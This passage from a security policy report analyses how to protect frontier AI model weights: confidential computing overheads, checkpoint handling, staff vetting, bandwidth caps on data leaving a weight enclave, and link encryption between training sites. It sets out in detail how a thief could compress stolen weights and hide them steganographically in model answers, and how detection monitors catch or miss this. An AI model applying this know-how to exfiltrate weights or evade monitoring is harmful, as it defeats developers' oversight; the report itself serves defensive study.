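| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

The first two results differ because of how the server gives instructions to the accelerator. Each instruction crosses an encrypted channel, which raises the time it takes from about 3 microseconds to 16. In a test that imitated a model producing its answers, the server sent about 181 instructions per step, and each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When Asad and Grunseid packaged the instructions into a single batch, the step took only 4 percent longer than it did without protection. Better software can remove most of the slowdown in running a model, but not in training one, where the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that accelerators exchange.

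In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith found a larger slowdown on older hardware. With protection on, two models running on a single accelerator produced tokens 15.0 and 17.5 percent more slowly. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the slower, protected speed, which gives the extra hardware needed to make up the loss. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token, and the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. The test ran with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested the H200, a later chip, and found that the slowdown is large for short questions and small batches but shrinks as questions and batches grow.

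The three studies support requiring confidential computing for running models before requiring it for training. A developer with up-to-date hardware and good engineers would lose little performance when running models. In training, a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent would add roughly 10 to 15 days to a 100-day run, which a company racing its competitors would resist.

The overhead in a frontier training run could be quite different, because Asad and Grunseid measured eight accelerators in one server, and a frontier run also sends encrypted data between thousands of servers. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks small. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its overhead.

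### Checkpoints

Checkpoints are difficult to protect because the operator needs to keep them for recovery, and each one is a copy that somebody could steal. The Foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strict access rules and checks against tampering. An operator can encrypt each checkpoint with its own key, so that destroying the key makes the copy useless. It can also sign the checkpoint's fingerprint when saving it and verify the signature before loading it.

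The signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the system saved it, but someone may have sabotaged the training before then. ETSI requires a platform to restore an interrupted run to the point where the fault occurred. This is the right approach after a power failure, but after weeks of hidden sabotage it would restore a run that had already been sabotaged.

A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours produces 540 of them. Keeping only the latest five would leave a thief much less to steal. But if the developer discovers on day 60 that someone began altering the training data on day 40, all five will be contaminated. If it had also kept one checkpoint a week, it could return to day 35 and lose 25 days of work. Keeping the latest five and about 13 weekly checkpoints is a reasonable compromise, with the weekly ones stored offline and two people required to open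 them.

A site can also avoid opening checkpoints for minor faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a training step.

The SL5 draft has no control specific to checkpoints, and early checkpoints may fall below its capability thresholds. A regulator could close this gap by requiring developers to protect every checkpoint in a run at the level they expect the finished model to need.

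### Two-person approval and staff vetting

A second approver makes theft harder for an insider acting alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a decryption key between two people so that neither half works alone. Otherwise, an administrator who can edit permissions could remove the second approver. The SP 800-53 catalogue suggests rotating the pairs so that two people have less opportunity to collude, and warns about using the control where an emergency needs an immediate response. Guo and Tomlinson want people to approve critical actions such as putting a model into public use, mainly to prevent mistakes. Approval does little if the second person gets hundreds of requests a day and accepts them without reading them.

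Vetting is meant to keep disloyal people out of these roles. Under the SL5 draft, a company gives each job one of five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for jobs with ordinary office access to level 5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the person and their referees. It repeats the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

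The obligations also increase with the level. Staff at level 3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level 4 they must also give notice of travel, and at level 5 they accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company watches level 5 staff most closely when they use the most sensitive systems.

A company can't search intelligence files, so its checks may miss a recruit whom a foreign service has prepared carefully. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5 or the government must take part. They also don't know how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether state laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring. None of these checks has an obvious equivalent for an AI agent with access to the same systems.

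### Supplier checks

A supplier can compromise a cluster before it is switched on. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to write the security features they need into their contracts and to extend the same duties to subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery, buyers test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They also inspect critical parts with techniques such as X-ray imaging.

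Sampling is good at finding faults that affect every chip but poor at finding a few altered ones. If a spy service has tampered with 30 of 300,000 accelerators and the buyer tests 1,000 at random, the sample has about a 10 percent chance of including any of the altered chips. Even if it does, the buyer still has to notice the alteration. Attestation may not help, because a chip altered in the factory could have a genuine key.

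The Foundation also points out that so few companies make AI hardware that customers have limited leverage over them. Thiergart and colleagues call for using several suppliers where possible and taking other precautions where it isn't. IAPS warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, and wants governments to map these components and move their production elsewhere, which would take years.

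Software and models from outside need checks too. Guo and Tomlinson report that in 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on the sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub to attack AI applications. They also report a large increase in malicious models on Hugging Face, which developers might download as a starting point for their own.

### How much the three documents cover

The SL5 draft has 43 controls in 10 families. Fourteen of the controls concern purchasing and suppliers, though ten of those mostly refer readers to NIST's existing supply-chain guide. The table compares the draft with the other two documents.

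| Subject | Guo and Tomlinson (SP 800-239) | Thiergart and colleagues (SL5 draft) | ETSI (TS 104 033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Describes attacks on them | No specific control | No specific requirement |
| Start-up and firmware | Advises hardware roots of trust | Requires signed firmware on accelerators | Requires secure boot |
| Weights in use | Advises confidential computing | Requires isolation that the accelerator controls | Requires an isolated environment |
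| Chip connections | No specific advice | Requires encryption between accelerators | Recommends protecting the processor–accelerator link |
| Recovery of training | Advises checkpoints and replay | No specific control | Requires a recovery service |
| Human approval | Advises it for critical actions | Requires two people for operations on weights | No specific requirement |
| Staff vetting | Out of scope | Five sensitivity levels | No specific requirement |
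| Suppliers | Describes the threats | 14 controls | Recommends a verifiable record of how a model was made |
| Several customers on one site | Describes the threats and advises monitoring | No specific control | Requires separation between customers |

The most serious gap is in the first row. The Foundation treats the management plane as one of the greatest dangers in a cluster, but neither of the two documents with detailed requirements includes any specifically for the controllers. An operator can apply SP 800-53's general controls on access and boundaries to the controllers, but would have to work out how.

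The ETSI standard leaves a smaller gap because it requires a platform to check its own start-up software but only recommends checking the AI model for alterations before running it. A site could therefore comply and still serve a sabotaged model. A regulator that adopted the ETSI text could fix this by changing one "should" to "shall".

### Shared cloud sites

The parties sharing a cloud site need protection from one another, a problem Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Suppose a hospital sends patients' records to a developer's model, which runs on a cloud company's machines. The hospital doesn't want anyone else to read the records, and the developer doesn't want anyone to copy or alter the weights. The cloud company doesn't want either customer's software to attack its machines.

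Other customers may be using the same hardware, and one might break out of its virtual machine or learn about a neighbour's work from its effect on shared equipment. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on Rowhammer attacks, in which a program reads the same part of memory so often that it flips nearby bits. On an accelerator, this can badly damage a model's accuracy. A customer who rents a whole server may be able to plant malicious firmware that remains for the next customer, unless the cloud company verifies the firmware between rentals.

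ETSI requires platforms to reserve each customer's share of an accelerator and prevent others from using it. It recommends doing this in hardware, giving customers control of their own encryption keys, and making it hard for customers to discover who else is on the site. A developer with highly dangerous model weights could avoid sharing accelerators by renting ones that nobody else uses, but it would still have to trust the cloud company.

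Confidential computing reduces the need to trust the cloud company. Before sending anything, the hospital and the developer each request attestation from the accelerator. If the result is acceptable, the hospital sends its records and the developer sends the key to its weights, both encrypted so that the cloud company can't read them. The company could still switch off the machines, and its technicians could still attempt a physical attack.

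Confidential mode limits how much the cloud company can see of what runs on its own machines. Asad and Grunseid explain that Nvidia disables detailed performance tracing in this mode because the traces could leak protected data. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log questions and answers to detect distillation, but a hospital would not want anyone to keep a log of its patients' records.

The detection software could run inside the sealed environment and send out only an alarm. ETSI recommends a detection service that works without access to a model's internals, which would suit this arrangement. The hospital would then have to trust the detection software. Attestation can confirm which version is running but not whether that version is harmless, so an independent reviewer would have to inspect the code and publish the fingerprint of the approved version.

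## Limiting how much data can leave

An outbound bandwidth limit is a hardware cap on how much data can leave a protected network each second. An intruder who gets past the controls inside the cluster, including confidential computing, may obtain a readable copy of the weights but still has to get it out of the building. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while most of its answers are short pieces of text, so an operator can set a cap that is fast enough for the answers but far too slow for the weights.

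Most defences against data theft depend on detecting the intruder. A cap on the rate of outgoing data works even without detection, because an intruder who has taken over every server and evaded every alarm still can't send data faster than the line carries it. The cap has to be in the hardware, for example in a link whose electronics can't run any faster, because an intruder could change a software setting.

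At least one leading developer has started using such limits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which the company calls more experimental than its other measures. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the model weights before being caught, but gives no figure. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

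### The arithmetic

The time *T*, in seconds, that a thief needs to copy the weights is:

T = 8W / (cB)

Here *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *B* is the cap in bits per second, and *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress the weights. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

A 2-terabyte (TB) model contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it without compression takes about 185 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), but only 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre.

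Legitimate traffic can be small enough to fit under the lower cap. A model that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends out 0.32 Mbit/s. That is 864 million tokens a day, or more than 200,000 for each of 4,000 employees.

A delay of 185 days gives the defenders time to find the intruder and makes the stolen weights less valuable. In the earlier example where open models catch up in eight months, a thief who gets the weights six months late can do only a sixteenth as much harm as one who gets them immediately.

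### What crosses the boundary of a weight enclave

The SL5 draft caps how much data can leave the weight enclave, which holds every system that trains, runs, adjusts or studies the model. The enclave sits inside a larger SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network and can include several buildings. Staff and less sensitive models operate in the larger network and send requests and approved code into the enclave. The cap applies to the model's outputs that come back.

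Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to keep outbound traffic small. The developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so their traffic never leaves it. It can also process outputs before they leave, for example by summarising many results together or by removing thinking tokens, the working notes that a model writes before its answer. If a model produces 100,000 tokens a second and 90% of them are thinking tokens, removing these cuts the traffic from 3.2 Mbit/s to 0.32 Mbit/s. Any monitor that checks the thinking tokens for signs of sabotage would then have to run inside the enclave.

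The model could also send out only the outline of an experiment, which a less capable model in the larger network would turn into code and run.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Data too large to send under the cap has to travel on encrypted disks, which may make training one model across several sites infeasible. The disks are also a way around the cap, since one can carry more in an afternoon than the line carries in months. Their security depends on the encryption, the guards and the people who approve each shipment.

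The draft lets each developer set its own cap on the speed of outgoing data, based on the size of its model and its view of the threat. The draft also adopts an SP 800-53 control that requires tests of whether data can leak out, but doesn't fix how often to run them. A regulator could instead specify the minimum time that a theft must take and leave the developer to calculate the cap. An inspector could test the cap by connecting a machine inside the enclave and trying to send data out faster than it allows.

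### Heavy use, compression and smaller models

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls when this isn't the case, and their own design has no public-facing systems. A popular public service producing 10 million tokens a second would need 320 Mbit/s, and a thief who could use all of that bandwidth would copy the 2 TB model in about 14 hours.

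The cap also has to cover the whole boundary rather than each server. If 10,000 servers each had their own 1 Mbit/s limit, a thief who controlled them all could send a different part of the model from each and finish in 27 minutes. A cap low enough to stop theft would also stop legitimate transfers of models, and Guo and Tomlinson note that an AI data centre's storage may share models, as well as tokens, with outside parties.

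Images, speech and video need far more bandwidth than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a thief who controls 200,000 user accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the bits that those accounts receive. The target is a 3.6 TB model, roughly the paper's estimate of GPT-4's size. Under these assumptions, stealing the model would take the following times.

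| What each account receives per day | No compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who sends data out only as text has about a 0.2 percent chance of finishing undetected without compression, and an 83 percent chance with it. The paper acknowledges that its model ignores the fact that a busier thief would be easier to notice. An operator can avoid most of the extra risk from images and video by generating them on separate servers, so that the language model itself sends out only text.

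Compression is the greatest threat to the cap. A company that compresses a model for its own use needs the small version to run well immediately, but a thief can repair the damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues split the weights into short groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a codebook, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. This shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they round to a factor of 16. After repair training on about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training, the model scored 54.9 percent on a multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 percent before compression.

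The evidence is weaker for larger models. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it got much less repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters could shrink 160 times, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not test the compressed model's performance. A compression factor of 16 is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, and a cautious regulator might use 100.

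| Cap | 2 TB, no compression | 2 TB, compressed 16 times | 2 TB, compressed 100 times | 200 GB, compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 12 days | 44 hours | 28 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 1 second |

The last column shows why smaller models are harder to protect. Developers often sell small, cheap versions of their best models, which attract the most traffic and so need the highest cap, although they have the fewest bytes to steal. *W* and *c* also have to be measured from the same starting point. If the operator already stores the weights at 4 bits each, a thief who compresses them to 1 bit gains a factor of 4, not the 16 they would gain from 16-bit weights.

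If a rule required that copying a 2 TB model take at least a year, the cap on outgoing data could be about 0.5 Mbit/s, assuming the model was not compressed. That is enough for nearly 16,000 tokens a second at 32 bits each. If the rule assumed the model could be compressed 16-fold, the cap would allow about 1,000 tokens a second, and with 100-fold compression only about 160. The operator could recover some of the lost capacity by compressing legitimate answers too. For example, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs only 17 bits.

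Brown and colleagues tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Extra training to make them less compressible raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. They also looked at continually rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, but found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement. A hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was stored worked better. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, though they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark can't stop a theft, but the developer can use it to identify which site leaked the weights.

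### Checking the answers themselves

The thief in these examples hides data in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. At many points in a sentence, several next words would work equally well, and the thief's software can choose among them to encode parts of the weights.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting stolen weights hidden in a model's answers by repeating the calculation. A model picks its words using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed, so a second machine with the same model, question and seed should pick the same words. The operator logs every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server checks a random sample that the thief can't predict. Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the server can process the finished answer in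 a single pass instead of one token at a time.

Machines that haven't been tampered with also sometimes produce different words, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen. In the experiments this could happen at only about 2 percent of tokens, so a thief has few places to hide data. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the check cut the information a thief could send to under 0.5 percent of what was possible before. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

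The calculation assumes that the thief has no other way to send signals, such as varying the timing of the replies, and that nobody has tampered with the logs or the checking server. The checking server holds another copy of the weights, so it needs as much protection as the servers it checks.

Turning these checks into a usable alarm is harder. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. It went off for nearly every honest stream of answers and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. They replaced it with a score that rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain and falls otherwise. The new monitor has at most a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs, as long as the traffic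 resembles the traffic used to calibrate it.

On four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the new monitor caught every thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only where two words were almost tied. On one model, the monitor caught every such thief who sent 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but on another it caught none who sent 0.030 bits per token in 250 answers.

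At 0.030 bits per token, that undetected thief would get about 300 bits a second from the internal service, which produces 10,000 tokens a second. Copying the 2 TB model would take more than 1,600 years, or about 17 years if it were compressed 100 times. On the public service, which produces 10 million tokens a second, copying it would take about 20 months, or 38 days if it were compressed 16 times. Checking the answers could therefore protect a busy public service that needs a high cap, if the results for small models hold for frontier ones.

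### What a cap does not protect

Small secrets pass through any usable cap almost instantly. A 256-bit cryptographic key crosses a 1 Mbit/s line in about a quarter of a millisecond. The undetected thief in the last experiment could send such a key in about 8,500 tokens, or around 30 average answers. If another thief has already stolen an encrypted disk of weights, the key that unlocks it exposes those weights despite the cap.

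Files describing research ideas are almost as small. A ten-page memo explaining a new training method is about 30 kilobytes and takes a quarter of a second to send. An employee can also remember the main idea. RAND identified 44 ways to attack this kind of know-how, and slowing the network blocks few of them.

Distillation uses only traffic that the cap is meant to allow. If a service produces 10,000 tokens a second, a rival whose accounts receive 1 percent of them would collect a billion tokens of answers in about 116 days. Re-running the answers wouldn't detect this either, because every answer is genuine. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals, but a rival may only want one particular skill. The operator has to rely on limiting each customer's use and looking for groups of accounts that work together. Removing the thinking tokens probably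 also helps, since they show a rival how the model reached its answers.

A cap can also make a service easier to disrupt. An intruder who fills a 1 Mbit/s line with junk blocks legitimate answers, so an operator that needs a reliable service would have to reserve capacity for those answers or keep a second capped line.

### One-way links and RAND's secure inference data centres

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so software can't reverse the flow. The receiver can't confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender usually adds redundant data to allow for errors.

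A site that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so it would need at least two diodes, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers. An intruder can't steal anything through the incoming diode or send commands through the outgoing one. But commands hidden in the questions could still get in through the incoming diode. A fast outgoing diode could also carry the weights out as easily as the answers, so it needs a bandwidth cap.

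In August 2026, RAND proposed secure inference data centres, which are SL5 sites for finished models. The design includes diodes, and its mathematical proofs cover the rules for passing messages between a site's separate parts. RAND wants designers to leave out every feature the site doesn't need, down to the circuits, because each extra feature gives attackers another target and has to be verified.

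RAND acknowledges that the sites are unsuitable for general use because their connectivity is limited, their software is fixed, and few people may enter. A model there couldn't freely search the web or use outside tools, and engineers couldn't quickly install an update. RAND recommends the sites for pilot projects and wants detailed design and prototyping to start now.

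## Protecting the links between sites

A cap on outgoing data suits a site that sends out only a model's answers, but not sites that train one model together. Those sites must exchange files as large as the model, often thousands of times a day, over cables that leave the guarded buildings.

### Why one run spans several sites

The main reason to spread a training run across several sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The run would span 23 sites, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because a distributed run has more points of failure and is harder to engineer.

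Microsoft has already begun to spread training runs across campuses because, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025), large jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. It built a dedicated network, the AI wide-area network (AI WAN), to join the campuses. The network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some newly laid and some bought years earlier for other uses, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

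Smaller companies can also link separate data centres into one cluster. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber now sells two sites 83 km apart this way, joined by 12 strands of fibre. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks and equipment for the same purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

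### What crosses the fibre, and how fast

In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how much to raise or lower each weight. The sites combine their gradients, make the same update and start the next batch. The gradient has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model.

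Sites also send each other checkpoints and training data. The table assumes a model with a trillion 16-bit weights (2 TB), checkpoints three times that size, and 4 bytes per token. Checkpoints are larger than the weights alone because they also store the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight.

| What crosses | Size | Time at 800 Gbit/s | Time at 400 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
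| One gradient, or one copy of the weights | 2 TB | 20 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| One checkpoint | 6 TB | 1 minute | 0.12 seconds |
| 30 trillion tokens of training data | 120 TB | 20 minutes | 2.4 seconds |

Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, gave the higher speed for the AI WAN, according to *multicluster training*. DriveNets (2026), which supplies WhiteFiber's network, reports 111.2 Tbit/s between WhiteFiber's two sites.

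Ordinary training needs speeds of this order. Epoch AI assumes that each batch takes about 5 seconds to process and allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that the run lasts at most 5 percent longer. Exchanging a 2 TB gradient in that time would require about 64 Tbit/s. At 800 Gbit/s, the exchange would take 20 seconds per batch, and the run would take five times as long unless the sites could compute and exchange data at the same time.

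Distance matters less, because light takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre of fibre, or roughly 5.5 milliseconds to cover 1,100 km. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. For Epoch AI's hypothetical model, which has 72 trillion weights and needs 6,000 Tbit/s between neighbouring sites, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

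### How attackers could reach a link

Few developers control the whole cable. WhiteFiber uses dark fibre from the carrier Zayo, which supplies the bare glass while the customer attaches its own equipment at the ends. Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, reports that Zayo will build, own and operate more than 8,000 miles of new fibre. Nvidia will use much of the capacity and other customers can have the rest. Even a privately owned cable runs for hundreds of kilometres beside public roads. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such links or insert themselves between the sites, but they don't specify any controls.

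An attacker can tap a fibre without cutting it by bending the glass sharply, so that a little light escapes, and recovering the signal with a sensitive detector. Amplifier huts along the route are also exposed. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the American and British signals intelligence agencies had tapped the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Google had not finished encrypting that traffic. Renting or owning the fibre therefore doesn't remove the need for encryption.

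An attacker who can also change the traffic could alter gradients to plant a backdoor or make the model worse.

Anyone with a digger can cut the cables between sites and stop them exchanging data. In July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, saboteurs cut long-distance fibre cables at several places in France.

Intruders can also take over the equipment that carries the traffic. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom they link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries described the methods of a hacking group that overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The intruders had altered the carriers' large backbone routers to keep long-term access, copied traffic passing through them, and used trusted connections to move into other networks. The agencies had seen them exploit only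 publicly known flaws. Cisco's security researchers found that in one case the intruders had kept access for more than three years.

These intrusions matter most for sites that buy a managed connection, because the carrier's routers handle every packet. Traffic on dark fibre bypasses those routers, but it still passes through the carrier's amplifiers, and the carrier's staff still have access to the line. The intrusions are also a reason not to rely on a carrier to notice an intruder.

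Encryption hides the contents of traffic, but not necessarily its pattern. Training traffic is easy to recognise because it consists of a few very large flows in synchronised bursts. Juniper's *training over 50km 800ge links with ptx routers* (2025) describes a test in which traffic averaged about 200 Gbit/s but could reach 800. Someone who saw a 20-second burst at 800 Gbit/s could work out that the model has about a trillion 16-bit weights. The gap between bursts would show how quickly the run was progressing, and a long silence would suggest a failure. Traffic patterns can also expose what users discuss with a chatbot. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft could often identify the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its packets.

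### Three places to encrypt

An operator can encrypt data at any layer of network equipment. MACsec is the usual standard for Ethernet, which connects neighbouring machines, and IPsec is the usual one for the internet protocol (IP), which routes packets across many networks. Optical encryption works on the light signal itself.

| Layer | What the equipment encrypts | What an eavesdropper still sees | Capacity lost with 4,200-byte packets |
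|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet (MACsec) | Each frame between two directly connected devices | Timing, sizes and device addresses | About 0.8% |
| IP (IPsec) | Each packet between two gateways, including across other companies' routers | Timing, sizes and gateway addresses | About 1.4% |
| Optical | Everything on one wavelength, as a continuous stream | That the line is lit | Almost none |

MACsec suits dark fibre, where the developer owns the devices at both ends. On a path through a carrier's equipment, each device may decrypt and re-encrypt the frame, so an intruder in the carrier's router could read it. IPsec avoids this because only the gateways at the two sites hold the keys. Optical encryption hides bursts of traffic best because the signal continues at the same rate when no data is being sent. An operator using MACsec or IPsec can get a similar effect by filling quiet periods with dummy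 data, but a link that is busy a quarter of the time then can't be used for anything else during the other three quarters.

Encryption adds very little delay. If each encryptor takes 5 microseconds and the data passes through four of them, the total is 20 microseconds, the same as adding 4 km of cable.

The number of devices is a bigger obstacle. If one encryptor handles 400 Gbit/s, a 400 Tbit/s link needs 1,000 at each end. Two layers of encryption would bring the total to 4,000, and somebody would have to install, update and monitor them all.

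### Authentication and keys

Encryption does not protect data if a site sets up a key with an impostor. Each encryptor therefore uses a secret identity key to sign the messages that set up a connection, and the two devices then agree on a temporary session key for the data. They also attach a cryptographic tag to every packet so that the receiver can reject any that were altered in transit.

The common encryption method, AES-GCM, fails badly if a device uses the same counter value twice with one key. The original version of MACsec had a 32-bit counter. At 800 Gbit/s with 4,200-byte packets, that counter runs out in about three minutes, so the devices would have to change keys at least that often. A later version has a 64-bit counter, and a rule for links this fast should require it.

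Operators often set up MACsec with one long-lived key that they type into both devices. An attacker who records the traffic and later obtains that key can recover the session keys and read the whole recording. The link is safer if the devices create a fresh secret for each session and then delete it, because an attacker who later steals a device cannot decrypt earlier traffic.

Even then, the recording could become readable if someone builds a large quantum computer, which would break the elliptic-curve mathematics that most devices use to agree on keys. AES with 256-bit keys, which encrypts the data itself, would be much harder to break. NIST published a replacement for the key agreement, ML-KEM, in August 2024. One exchange with its middle-sized version takes about 2.3 kilobytes, which crosses an 800 Gbit/s link in 23 nanoseconds, so speed is no reason to delay adopting it. The slow part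 of the change is replacing and recertifying equipment. The US National Security Agency (NSA) plans to require new equipment for national security systems to support post-quantum algorithms from January 2027.

How urgently a link needs post-quantum encryption depends on what it carries. In the earlier example, open models catch up with stolen weights in eight months, so a thief who waited ten years to decrypt them would gain little. Training data that includes patients' records stays sensitive for decades, and so does a model that an army still uses. A cautious operator can combine ML-KEM with the older key-exchange method, so that an attacker has to break both.

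### Separate routes and guarded cable

Two cables give little protection against a cut if they share a trench or a bridge. The second route has to be physically separate for its whole length. A developer can confirm this only if the carrier provides maps and agrees not to move the circuit.

A second route of 1,100 km would cost about $66 million at Epoch AI's prices of $53,000 per kilometre for burying fibre and $6,700 per kilometre for materials. An idle 600 MW campus wastes $600,000 an hour at the rate assumed earlier, so the second route would pay for itself once it had prevented about 110 hours of outages. Renting an existing route would usually be cheaper.

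Guarding a cable is practical only over short distances. Between buildings on one campus, the cable can run through a protected distribution system, a hardened or alarmed pipe that guards inspect regularly. Over 1,100 km, the best substitute is equipment that detects digging or a clumsy tap by measuring tiny changes in the light in the cable, but someone still has to travel to the site to investigate.

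### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues allow an SL5 network to span several sites, including distant offices, but each link between sites must pass through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The inner device encrypts the data and the outer one encrypts the result, so any data leaked from the outer device is still encrypted, and the outer device still protects the data if the inner one fails to encrypt it.

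Suppliers' security products are sometimes compromised. In December 2015, for example, Juniper disclosed that one of its firewall products contained unauthorised code that would let an attacker who knew about it decrypt the private connections the firewall protected. A second encryptor from another company would have kept that traffic secret.

The benefit of using two devices from different suppliers depends on the devices failing independently. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of defeating each device and their flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.25 percent. If a fifth of the flaws are in a chip or software library that both suppliers use, the chance rises to about 1.2 percent. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, so their devices could still share parts. A regulator adopting the link rules should therefore ask suppliers to list their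 components. It should also add a post-quantum algorithm, because the rules name none and two devices that use the same elliptic-curve method would both fail against a quantum computer.

Each encryptor also needs a certificate at Level 3 or above, out of four levels, under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. A Level 3 device has to identify each operator individually and erase its keys when someone opens it. Certification covers the cryptography, but the network software around it can still have flaws. US agencies and their contractors can buy equipment that the NSA itself certifies, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest this equipment may be preferable where the government cooperates.

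Traffic from a weight enclave has stricter rules. Once it leaves the shielded area, it must travel in a protected distribution system even if it is encrypted. The usual US rules for rooms that handle classified information require this only for unencrypted traffic. With the extra protection, a thief who obtains a key still has no recorded traffic to decrypt. Read strictly, the rule would also cover a model's answers on their way to an office in another city, where nobody could guard the whole cable. A later version of the rule should specify where the protected distribution system may end.

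The draft does not settle how to handle outages. Encryptors for secret data normally fail closed, so a broken device blocks traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. With two in series, a fault in either one stops the link. Thiergart and colleagues list suitable backup arrangements among their open questions. One option is a complete pair of encryptors on each of two routes, with separate keys, which doubles the number of devices again.

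### What the grid's link standard leaves to the owner

CIP-012, the power grid's security standard for links between control centres, has been in force since July 2022, and a broader version took effect in July 2026. The standard covers the data that operators use to monitor the grid and to judge whether it could withstand the next failure, but it exempts spoken communications.

An owner has to write and carry out a plan that reduces the risk of anyone reading or altering this data as it travels between control centres. The 2026 version also requires the plan to address loss of the link and explain how the owner will start to restore it. The owner records which protections it uses and where. If different companies run the two control centres, the plan has to divide the responsibilities between them.

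| | CIP-012 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | One option; the owner chooses the method | Two encryptors in series |
| Certified equipment | No requirement | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 |
| Suppliers | No requirement | Two different ones |
| Losing the link | Plan for prevention and recovery | Open question |
| Enforcement | Audits and fines | None, because the draft is voluntary |

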